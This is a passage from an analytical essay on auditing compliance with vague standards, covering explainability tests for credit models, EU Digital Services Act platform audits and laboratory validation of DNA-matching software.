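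In a slightly extended version of one of their examples, four factors count against a credit applicant. Missed payments raise the model's risk score by 3, and recent applications for credit raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise it by 4, but neither raises it alone. The auditor wants to know whether missed payments or heavy credit use is the better reason for the refusal.

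- A *comprehensiveness* test removes the named factor and measures how far the score falls. Without heavy credit use it falls by 4, and without missed payments by 3, so heavy credit use is the better reason.
- A *sufficiency* test keeps only the named factor and measures how much of the score remains. Missed payments alone still contribute 3. Heavy credit use alone contributes nothing, so missed payments are the better reason.

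Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a third approach for the letters that American lenders must send to refused applicants. It uses a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with one approved reference profile and divides joint effects between the factors involved. In this example, it assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a letter with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

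Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that it is wrong to divide a joint effect between factors. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time would attribute the penalty to neither. They recommend that auditors justify their choice of test by reference to the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose, and its purpose. For American refusal letters, all three support comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo method allows this comparison, although its published illustration used a much stronger profile.

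In the invented audit, a loan officer wants to know whether to accept or override a recommendation, so by the same reasoning the auditor could reasonably test whether the stated reasons identify what would reverse it. The report should explain this choice of test alongside the 82%, since another defensible test might have produced a different figure.

An auditor can use the setting to fill in a requirement's details, but has no obvious authority to choose what the law values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests share one idea of faithfulness, which is that an explanation's claim about the model should be correct, and differ in how they fill in the details. Jacobs and Wallach think the dispute over fairness is deeper, because people hold conflicting ideas of what it is, and choosing between them means choosing between values. "Explainability" looks more like fairness here, since NIST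 and ISO disagree on whether it concerns how a system works or why it gave a result.

### Why auditors drift towards documents

Commercial pressures favour the document check, even if the auditor knows its weaknesses. It is the cheapest of the three, because one person can do it from the firm's files. The matching test requires someone who can run the model, plus access to old versions and data. The prediction test takes 40 loan officers away from their work. A University of Tokyo study group that included staff from the audit firm Deloitte points out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) that AI audits need knowledge of auditing, AI, law, ethics and the client's industry. One person is unlikely to know all five, so a thorough audit needs a team, and the fee may not cover it.

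Liability also gives auditors a reason to prefer checks whose results are hard to dispute. Ema and colleagues point out that an auditor who approves the safety of a self-driving car's AI system might be legally responsible for far more than the fee if the car later causes an accident. They suggest that auditors may need exemptions or insurance, since few would otherwise take the work. A statement that twelve documents exist is hard to prove wrong, but a statement that a model's reasons are accurate could be wrong in any case the auditor didn't sample, and every refused applicant might have a reason to challenge it.

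Counting documents is also easier to repeat than sampling reasons. Any other auditor who counts the documents will find twelve. But suppose the true rate of matching reasons is exactly 82% and a second auditor draws a new sample of 500. About one time in nine, that auditor will find fewer than 400 matches and fail the firm for falling below 80%. The model may also have changed in the meantime. Ema and colleagues note that some systems keep learning after their release, and that an auditor may struggle to tell whether a different output comes from learning or from a fault. An audit firm that worries about being contradicted therefore has good reason to prefer evidence that doesn't change, such as the document count.

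Lam and colleagues also observe that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients, so companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. In the example, a company that had run the tests privately would know which criterion to ask for.

Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". If the software firm expected a document check, it would produce the twelve documents because the auditor would ask for them. Verma and colleagues also distinguish auditability from explainability. A system is auditable if outsiders can systematically evaluate it against set requirements, even if no one can explain its outputs. Complete files are good evidence of auditability, which a reader could easily mistake for the quality the law requires.

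### The case for checking process

Auditors can justify checking a firm's process on stronger grounds than convenience. They can inspect the whole process, so they can stand behind what they find. An opinion on how a model will behave extrapolates from 500 past cases to thousands of future ones, and developers may retrain the model before the report comes out. For a lender, evidence that the firm tests every new version and fixes the ones that fail may be a better guide to next year's model than a single sample from last year's. An auditor who only checks the firm's own tests also keeps the critical distance that Lam and colleagues value.

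Article 13 also requires instructions for use, so their absence would be a breach. Loan officers can use them to learn about limitations that no sample of explanations would reveal, such as groups of applicants for whom the model performs badly.

This defence supports a stronger check than the one in the example. Counting documents shows only that they exist, while Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Six of the twelve entries apply only "where applicable", "when appropriate" or under a similar condition, so a firm could respond to half of the entries with notes explaining why nothing was needed. An auditor who checks process should at least question those notes and compare a sample of the documents with the system itself.

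The bigger danger is that people may misread the result. Ema and colleagues warn that auditors who can't examine an AI system directly can give assurance only about the organisation's internal controls, while the public may expect them to guarantee that the system works. A report titled "Article 13 transparency audit" that covers only documents would widen this gap, even if every sentence in it were true.

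Auditors can combine the approaches by making the test part of the process they check. In the example, a criterion could require the firm to run a specified matching test on every new version and hold back any that miss a pass mark set in advance. The auditor would inspect the records, then pick some cases and watch the firm repeat the test on them. This costs less than an independent study and gives the auditor something definite to verify. Someone still has to choose the matching test and the pass mark, and if neither the law nor the regulator sets them, the firm is likely to propose its own.

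## Who decides what the words mean? Audits of large online platforms in Europe

In the European Union, the companies behind large online platforms already propose what vague legal terms mean, and auditors then check the companies against those meanings. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, YouTube, Amazon and Google Search, to commission and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor assesses whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include publishing reports, protecting minors and explaining how algorithms choose what people see.

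Some of these duties are precise, but many depend on words such as "promptly", "frequently" and "reasonable". Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, so anyone can see how auditors applied such words.

### The platform supplies the benchmarks

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) contains the detailed rules for these audits. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance on every duty, and Article 8 gives them three possible conclusions:

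- **Positive.** The platform complied.
- **Positive with comments.** The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative.** The platform did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform met every other duty. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why, and audit firms usually report such cases as a disclaimer of opinion.

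Two other articles determine what the auditor measures the platform against. Article 5 requires the platform to send the auditor the benchmarks it uses "to assert or monitor compliance" before testing starts. Under Article 10, the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of tests or samples. If a platform's benchmark for answering complaints is 72 hours, for example, the auditor can pick any complaints and examine the logs, but will normally look for answers that took longer than 72 hours.

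The Commission's draft of May 2023 gave auditors more freedom than the final version. Holistic AI's *Digital Services Act*, an article by a firm that sells these audits, compares the two. Under the draft, auditors could also give a "positive with comments" opinion when they had applied criteria different from the platform's benchmarks. In the final version, the term covers only auditors who include remarks on those benchmarks. An auditor who thought 72 hours too slow could have tested against 24 hours under the draft, whereas the final text suggests testing against 72 hours and adding a remark.

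The large audit firms had asked for a change. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum (2023), the draft drew 44 replies, and auditors said that they would struggle to establish criteria independently if neither platforms nor third parties supplied benchmarks. They feared that reports would not be comparable and that the task might compromise their independence. Others made different proposals:

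- CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023), written for an association of technology companies, proposed limiting the first audits to "binary" duties and adding the others as regulators and courts clarified them.
- Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, proposed limited assurance in the first year, until platforms and auditors shared an understanding of the criteria. On the IAASB's reasoning, lowering the level of assurance would not have made up for vague criteria.
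- CCP, a research centre at the University of East Anglia, warned that the first auditors would end up setting the concepts and benchmarks unless somebody else did the work beforehand.

The Commission kept reasonable assurance and left the terms undefined, because it considered a detailed approach premature.

Readers disagree about what the final text means. Deloitte, which audits several platforms, concluded that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors can substitute their own criteria for management's. Anna Morandini, a doctoral researcher, wrote in the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* (2023) that the regulation leaves the definition of criteria to auditors. The phrase "on the basis of" could support either reading, since an auditor can start from a benchmark and then depart from it. The change from the draft favours Deloitte's reading, as does a recital that describes an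 auditor finding a platform compliant "according to the benchmarks reported by the audited provider".

Both readings leave open what an auditor should do when a benchmark falls short of the law. Auditors can make a remark only when the platform has complied, so an auditor who uses a remark to criticise the benchmark has already accepted that benchmark as the test of compliance.

### Explaining how a platform chooses what people see

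The DSA's closest equivalent to an explainability requirement is Article 27, which covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts, videos or products. A platform must describe the "main parameters" of these systems in "plain and intelligible language", including at least the criteria that matter most in choosing what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them at any time using a "directly and easily accessible" control. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests.

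The Act doesn't define "plain and intelligible language" or which criteria count as the most significant. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared how platforms filled the gaps:

| Term | TikTok | Pinterest | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Main parameters" | Broad categories of signals | Those most significant in determining recommendations | The primary factors determining the output |
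| "Plain and intelligible language" | Written for a general audience with varying technical skills | No acronyms or complex or technical terms | Straightforward vocabulary that is easy to understand |
| "Directly and easily accessible" | Redacted | First shown as a pop-up where the ranking takes place, then one click away | Available to all users |

Facebook defined accessible controls as "intuitive, reliable, and easy-to-find entry-points". YouTube and X left "main parameters" open.

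These differences can determine whether a platform passes. Suppose a video's ranking depends mostly on how long people watch it and hardly at all on their comments. A description that lists "your interactions with videos" could satisfy TikTok's definition because it names a broad category of signals. An auditor using Snap's definition could object that it doesn't single out viewing time, the primary factor.

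The definitions of plain language also require different evidence. An auditor can check Pinterest's definition by looking for jargon on the page, although a page without acronyms can still confuse people. The definitions used by Snap and TikTok concern what readers can understand, so a proper check would require testing the text on readers. None of the three specifies how many readers must understand the text or how to measure their understanding.

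The auditors' tests varied as well. EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, audited four of the six platforms below:

| Platform | Auditor | How the auditor tested the recommender duties |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and compared the published parameters with the model's documentation and code |
| Pinterest | EY | Examined documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
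| Snapchat | EY | Sampled recommender systems and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| Facebook | EY | Looked at the system card (the company's description of the system), a sample of changes and the control in the interface |
| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes made during the year to confirm that the options worked throughout |
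| X | FTI Consulting | Planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

Chapman compares the situation to financial auditing without standard processes or definitions, where results depend on which firm does the work. But EY used four approaches to the same duty, so the choice of firm can't explain all the variation. Some variation is reasonable because the systems differ. Still, a reader who sees positive conclusions for two EY clients can't assume that both passed the same test.

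The YouTube test was the strongest because the auditors checked what the system did, but it showed only that the options have some influence. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and pointed out that the auditors did not measure how large the influence was. An option that changed one recommendation in a hundred could pass. The Snapchat auditors checked whether the platform followed its process, so a platform with lax approval policies could pass by following them.

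None of the tests Chapman describes involved asking users whether they understood the explanation. Chapman notes that platforms regularly test design changes on users, so the data may already exist.

Explanations can also be false. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relies on a platform's description of its own system could repeat such an error without noticing. EY compared YouTube's published parameters with the platform's code, which offers some protection. But Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY declines in the same report to vouch for how YouTube's algorithms are designed, run or monitored. EY's other reports carry similar disclaimers, as do reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

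Auditors took equally varied approaches to Article 26(3), which bans advertisers from targeting people through profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions. EY noted that YouTube doesn't offer advertisers targeting options that use such data, and that whoever controlled the data for Facebook and Instagram was contractually responsible for it. KPMG tested whether TikTok's moderation system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. All three checks concern explicit use of sensitive data. Solarova and colleagues point out that an advertiser might reach much the same people through permitted categories, which none of these checks would detect.

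### Management's definitions at Facebook

EY's report on Facebook shows most clearly how a company's interpretation of the law becomes the standard it is audited against. Holznagel found that EY copied the wording of each legal duty into the report as the audit criterion and added "management's definition" where Meta, Facebook's owner, had one. Under its service agreement with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. In the report, EY stated that Meta was responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms".

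Meta's definitions included the following:

- **Complaints.** Article 20(4) requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions in a "timely" way and to reverse mistaken decisions "without undue delay". Meta defined both terms as 72 hours.
- **Repeat offenders.** Article 23(1) requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, for a "reasonable period of time". Meta's threshold is seven infringements in a year, and the first suspension is a 24-hour block limited to a particular territory. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient.
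- **Minors.** Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta defined reasonable certainty as the age the user has stated.

Each definition turns an open-ended standard into something close to a rule, as Kaplow would want, but the company bound by the rule wrote it. EY could then audit precisely, looking for complaints that took longer than 72 hours or users with seven infringements whom Meta had not blocked. The definition excludes a user with six infringements, however serious the posts.

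The definition of minors removes nearly all the difficulty of complying with the duty. A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult, so an auditor could not find a breach if the platform showed that child profiled advertising. Meta went beyond Article 28(2) by removing all advertising for users it identified as minors. But the definition excludes the harder question under "reasonable certainty", which is what a platform should infer about children who lie about their age. EY reported that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorts minors from adults. The published report gives neither the method nor an accuracy figure.

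Meta defined "without undue delay" for Article 20 but not for Article 22(1), which uses the same phrase for notices from trusted flaggers, organisations officially recognised for spotting illegal content. EY still reached a conclusion on the Article 22(1) duty, so it must have had some idea of how much delay would be too much, even though it had declined in the service agreement to interpret the law. Readers of the report can't tell what interpretation EY used.

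An auditor who doesn't consider what a duty is for may also overlook a doubtful way of meeting it. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram's option without profiling was "non-sticky", meaning the user's choice didn't last. Holznagel thinks this probably breaches Article 38, because people need to be able to make an effective choice. EY confirmed that a control existed and that users could reach it easily, but didn't mention this problem.

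### Results of the first round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) covers all nineteen reports from the first round, including those KPMG wrote itself. Seventeen followed the IAASB's standard, ISAE 3000. KPMG couldn't tell what standard the other two, on X and Wikipedia, had used to reach reasonable assurance. Every report contained at least one conclusion other than "positive", and only Wikipedia's had no negative ones. Nine platforms received disclaimers of opinion on several points.

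These figures don't support the simplest criticism, that paid auditors approve everything. Before the audits, CCIA Europe had feared the opposite, that cautious auditors might find it almost impossible to reach a positive conclusion on vague duties. The conclusions seem to have depended partly on the duty, with negative ones clustered around systems for reporting illegal content, gaps in terms and conditions, and transparency reports. KPMG traced the negative conclusions mostly to missing controls, incomplete records and failures to follow the platforms' own procedures and benchmarks. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which also reviewed all nineteen reports, found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's published transparency data.

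The pattern was different for Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to public health or to civic debate. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors mostly gave positive conclusions, sometimes with comments, and largely confined themselves to procedure, checking that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure for reducing it. For example, platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact", and auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not identify any feature that should have triggered an assessment, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

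Auditors also disagreed about how to treat duties they couldn't test. Article 21 gives users access to outside bodies that settle disputes, but the Commission hadn't yet published its official list of those bodies. Zalando's auditor gave a disclaimer of opinion. According to KPMG, other auditors left similar obligations out of scope or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had done what it could. A ranking of platforms by number of positive conclusions would therefore partly reflect their auditors' conventions.

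### No opinion while the Commission investigates

EY gave no conclusion on fourteen of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both sets of duties included the main ones on systemic risk and the duty to protect minors. The Commission was already investigating the platforms, and EY reasoned that the Commission's inquiries might turn up significant contrary evidence that the auditors had not seen.

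The firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Albert suspects the firms were also worried about liability, since an auditor who approves a platform could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later finds a breach.

Professional rules require auditors who lack sufficient evidence to say so, and the Commission's regulation allows for that. But it is hard to see why an investigation would leave an auditor with too little evidence, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Article 10 requires auditors to run tests when they have reasonable doubts about a platform's information. Holznagel argues that an open investigation is a good reason for doubt. If so, an investigation should lead to more testing.

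The disclaimers also covered some of the duties on which an auditor's interpretation would have been most useful. One was Article 14(1), which requires terms and conditions to be written in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". EY gave no conclusion on this duty for Facebook, but X's auditor found a way to test it.

### X changes its auditor

X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four. To audit compliance with Article 14(1), FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed its benchmark. Such tests typically score a text by the length of its words and sentences. They can't detect a short, simple sentence that misleads, but another auditor could repeat them and get the same score. Article 27's requirement of "plain and intelligible language" is similar enough to Article 14(1)'s that auditors could test recommender explanations in the same way.

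FTI also gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves borderline posts up but limits how many people see them. X's risk assessment treated the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected X to consider whether leaving such posts up also created risks. FTI was making a judgement about what Article 34 requires, which the other firms largely avoided doing.

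Holznagel notes that FTI, like the other auditors, mostly didn't state its criteria, so readers have to infer them from its reasoning. Zornetta points out that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found that X had breached it. X may also have been less compliant than other platforms, so FTI's negative conclusions don't by themselves show that it was stricter than other auditors.

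X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about how to interpret the duties, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Because the law was vague, FTI could interpret it in its own way, but X also had a reason to disregard FTI's conclusions.

X replaced FTI with BDO for the second round, whose reports appeared in late November 2025. BDO followed the European Contact Group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the points under investigation. Of the nineteen companies that had by then published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

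X was entitled to switch auditors. The DSA doesn't require continuity, and it bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. X's motive is unproven, and companies can switch without having received a harsh report. AliExpress did so after its first auditor gave disclaimers on systemic risk. Still, X's previous auditor had found it in breach of its systemic-risk duties, and the new one gave no opinion on them.

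The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaching transparency duties but continued to investigate X's compliance with its systemic risk duties. Albert, writing after the fine, found that the Commission had still not formally addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions in this way. Investigations and appeals can last for years, so this practice could leave gaps in the third round of reports, due in late 2026, and in several later rounds.

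### Should auditors interpret the law?

Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the DSA's vague terms themselves. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA, and they cannot assess whether a platform suspends users who "frequently" break the law without deciding what "frequently" means. If they leave that decision to the platform, they assess compliance with the platform's interpretation instead. Holznagel takes the "benchmarks" in the Commission's regulation to mean compatible metrics, such as how a platform measures response times. Under this reading, a platform may choose to measure them in hours, but the auditor still has to decide how many hours are too many.

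The audit firms and platforms make two arguments in reply. Article 10 ties the criteria to the platform's benchmarks, and Deloitte's reading of the drafting history is hard to dismiss. CCIA Europe adds that professional standards bar auditors from giving legal advice, and that platforms will face inconsistent verdicts if each firm interprets the Act for itself. Holznagel accepts that verdicts would differ but regards this as an advantage, because lower courts also disagree at first and competing readings may help regulators and the public settle on a good one.

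The comparison with courts is only partly convincing. A higher court can resolve a disagreement between lower courts, but a platform that dislikes its auditor's interpretation can hire another auditor, as X did. More interpretation by auditors would therefore work best if the Commission responded to it and asked questions when a platform changed auditors.

But the auditors' own professional rules weaken the claim that definitions are entirely up to the client. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to consider whether criteria are suitable, which they can do without telling the client how to comply. When EY accepted "stated age" as the meaning of "reasonable certainty", it implicitly accepted that this definition covered what the report's readers needed to know about children on Facebook. EY could have explained that judgement without giving legal advice.

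The regulation also gives auditors a limited way to object, by adding remarks on benchmarks, and KPMG reports that some did. Several platforms had presented benchmarks too ambiguous to test, which was one of the themes in conclusions that were "positive with comments". This objection concerns whether auditors can use a definition and has little bearing on whether the definition is faithful to the law. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook report where EY explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

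### What published definitions make possible

Before the audits, outsiders could only guess how Meta interpreted "frequently". Now that its threshold of seven infringements is public, a campaign group can argue that it is too high, a competitor can announce a lower one, and the Commission can decide whether it is acceptable. Auditors can also check whether a platform meets a limit it has published, such as 72 hours. Some of the negative conclusions in the first round arose because platforms had missed their own benchmarks.

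Companies can remove confidential information from the public reports, and TikTok's definition of "directly and easily accessible" is among the passages removed. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full version, so they can still object to the definition, but users and researchers can't.

Published definitions can also become entrenched if nobody contests them. Other platforms may copy a lenient one, and the next auditor may treat it as normal practice. Zornetta cites a comment from the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, that companies supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". The legal scholarship led us to expect that whoever must apply a word first would get to define it. Here the platforms got to define the words, in signed, public agreements.

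The Commission could take back some of that power without amending the DSA. It can promote voluntary European or international standards for these audits and issue guidelines on particular duties, as it did in 2025 for the protection of minors. Auditors may cite such guidelines when they comment on a platform's benchmarks, so an auditor who doubts a definition no longer has to rely on their own reading of the law.

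## Can an audit satisfy a vague standard and miss its purpose? The case of DNA-matching software

A technical standard can supply definitions that a law leaves out, but standards can be vague too. American crime laboratories have a standard for testing the software that helps them link suspects to DNA from crime scenes. It concerns adequate testing rather than explanation, but its vagueness raises the same problem for anyone checking compliance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five test reports from four laboratories with the standard's wording and its aims. All five reports could count as compliant, but none fully met the aims.

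### What the software does

DNA from a crime scene often comes from several people. Laboratories examine about twenty locations in the DNA, and each person has at most two variants at each. Five variants at one location therefore point to at least three people. Contributors may share variants, though, and someone who left very little DNA may hardly show up. Probabilistic genotyping software tries many combinations of genetic profiles and gives more weight to those that better explain the laboratory's result.

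The software then compares these combinations with the profile of a known person, such as the defendant, and reports a likelihood ratio. For a three-person mixture, this could be:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA result if the defendant and two unknown people contributed) ÷ (probability of the result if three unknown people contributed)

A ratio of 1,000,000 means that the result is a million times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if they did not. It does not mean that the odds are a million to one that they contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000,000 raises them to 100 to 1, while a ratio of 1,000 raises them only to 1 to 10. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds.

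Before running the software, an analyst has to enter the number of people who contributed to the sample. In a real case nobody knows the true number, so the analyst estimates it.

### Why courts look at a laboratory's own tests

The developer tests the software first. Each laboratory must then carry out an "internal validation" before using the software in cases, partly because the laboratory's equipment and its analysts' choices affect the results. One aim is to establish the range of samples for which the software performs acceptably in that laboratory. Federal judges excluded likelihood ratios in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025) because the samples fell outside this range.

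Jin and colleagues treat internal validations as audits, but these validations are not very independent, since the laboratory is checking both its own staff and a product it wants to use as a customer.

The standard for these validations is the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board. The academy set up the board in 2015, after a National Academy of Sciences report found wide shortcomings in forensic science. In ASB 018, "shall" marks a mandatory, auditable provision and "should" marks a recommendation. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the documents that demonstrate compliance.

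In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the judge found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. In *TrueAllele® Casework System* (2023), Cybergenetics argues that its own product meets ASB 018.

### Reading each requirement as leniently as possible

Jin and colleagues took their reports from a voluntary public repository run by ASCLD, the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. Two came from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County in Florida, and Maryland. They date from 2016 to 2024 and run to more than 280 pages. All concern STRmix, one of the two leading products. Its makers said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it.

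The researchers listed every "shall" that applies to internal validation and turned most of them into questions. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading:

| What ASB 018 requires of the laboratory | What the researchers asked of each report |
|---|---|
| To "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Does any part of the report address each of them? |
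| To "consider" the effect of getting the number of contributors wrong | Does any part consider the effect on some aspect of the system's behaviour? |
| To perform "sufficient" studies of variability | Did the laboratory test at least two samples that capture one source of variability? |
| To evaluate which sample types, and how many samples, are appropriate | Does any part claim that the samples suit the software's intended use? |

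Every report passed. The researchers then inferred the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet. They understood the main aim to be that each laboratory should set limits on when it may use the software.

### "Consider" the number of contributors

The number of contributors matters a great deal, as NYC OCME's *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data*, New York's 2021 report, makes clear. (OCME is the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the laboratory.) Five trained analysts agreed on an estimate for each sample without relying on the true number. They underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The laboratory then compared the samples with people who really had contributed to them:

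| True contributors | Number entered | Comparisons | Ratio wrongly below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Too low | 144 | 54 (38%) |
| Four | Correct | 172 | 6 (3%) |
| Five | Too low | 125 | 54 (43%) |
| Five | Correct | 25 | 0 |

The wrong number probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because analysts are most likely to miss people who left very little DNA, and the software would perform poorly on those people even with the right number. The last row is also based on very few comparisons.

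When the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested how often the software was right, they entered the true number of contributors to each DNA sample. Their results therefore show how accurate the software is when analysts never miscount. ASB 018 permits this because it covers performance and analysts' inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory can measure errors using the true number, then change the number in another experiment and see how the likelihood ratio changes. It has then "considered" the effect without measuring how many errors miscounting causes. The standard also defines the "system" as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

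The New York laboratory made a similar assumption about its staff after running 34 one-person samples that contained more DNA than recommended. Five gave a ratio of zero for the true contributor, and three failed to run. The laboratory wrote that trained analysts would recognise such results and rerun the sample. That may well be true, but Jin and colleagues found no experiment that tested it.

It isn't always clear that the laboratory did the testing. Colorado's report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 requires that the laboratory "shall validate" the software, and on the lenient reading a laboratory can comply by only reviewing someone else's study.

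### "Address" performance with "sufficient" studies

ASB 018 defines validation as showing that a process meets its "predetermined specifications", but laboratories are not required to write any specifications down. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly pointed to non-contributors up to 1.3% of the time and missed true contributors up to 16% of the time. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The software would have failed if the laboratory had announced a 10% limit on missed contributors. It would have passed with a 20% limit, but a defence lawyer or prosecutor could have disputed that figure. Without any limit, the laboratory could have described even a 30% miss rate as "as expected".

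All five reports had the same weakness. They stated that ratios for true contributors should be "high", without saying how high.

Precision means how much the likelihood ratio varies when an analyst runs the same data again. It varies because STRmix samples the possible combinations at random. All three laboratories "addressed" precision, but they did so differently. Maryland tested it on one four-person sample. New York's 2021 study used eight samples, ranging from two to five people, and ran each ten times. The ratios for a single sample differed by one to four orders of magnitude, so the largest was up to about 10,000 times the smallest, although the laboratory's overall conclusion about each sample stayed the same. Palm Beach did not measure precision for the version it was validating, and relied instead on its validation of an earlier version and on its other experiments.

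The sample sizes varied just as much. Maryland tested 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures in its main experiment, while New York tested 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures. None of the five reports discussed whether its samples were sufficient. Software that made no errors on 17 samples could still fail on as many as about one in six such samples, at 95% confidence. With 40 samples, the limit would be about one in fourteen. ASB 018 sets no minimum sample size and doesn't require laboratories to justify the number they choose.

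Laboratories also tended to leave difficult samples out of the most informative tests. The standard requires them to include "compromised" DNA, such as degraded samples, but doesn't make clear whether every experiment must include some or only the validation as a whole. New York's 2021 study simulated degradation by editing the software's input files for two one-person samples. This shows how the software handles one degraded profile, but gives little evidence of how it handles a degraded mixture of four people's DNA.

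### "Limitations" without limits

ASB 018 describes internal validation as determining the system's limitations, but it doesn't define "limitations" or require a laboratory to state any. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* is clearer, saying that limitations establish the range of DNA profiles on which a laboratory can use the software effectively. But it also states that AAFS does not intend its factsheets to interpret any part of a standard, so a laboratory could reasonably ignore this explanation.

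None of the five reports ruled out any type of sample because of the errors it found. New York concluded that the software was "suitable for use on casework samples", with no exception for five-person mixtures. After several false negatives, Colorado advised its analysts to be cautious in such situations.

New York did set another kind of limit, treating any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as support for neither side. The evidence behind this is substantial, because in about 3.7 million comparisons with people who had not contributed to the sample, only one ratio exceeded 1,000. But the laboratory had simulated those people from the frequencies of variants in the population, and real suspects may be related to a true contributor and share far more variants with them. Jin and colleagues add that the limit does not stop a laboratory from presenting an extreme false positive.

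The standard also doesn't require a laboratory to state the range of casework it intends to analyse, even though test samples must represent that range and any boundary depends on it. None of the five laboratories stated it, so the researchers couldn't check whether the samples were representative. They accepted general claims instead, such as that the software was "fit for its intended purpose".

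Outsiders would struggle to fill these gaps from the reports, some of which describe the test mixtures only as "varying" in their proportions and amounts of DNA. ASB 018 requires laboratories to document their studies, but only recommends, using the word "should", that they include enough detail to reproduce them.

### What five reports can support

About a hundred American laboratories have probably validated STRmix, so five reports from four laboratories are a small sample. Jin and colleagues think the findings may extend to other laboratories that used the same developer's template and industry guidelines, but warn against applying them to all validations. They also read only the validation reports. ASB 018 requires laboratories to base their interpretation protocols on validation, and some laboratories may have put limits in their casework manuals rather than in those reports. The judges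 in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* found usable boundaries in other laboratories' studies.

The lenient reading shows what the wording allows, but a strict accreditation assessor might still reject "as expected" as a conclusion. The aims are also partly the researchers' interpretation, since the standard doesn't list them. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. They have seen dozens of validations and view them as critics.

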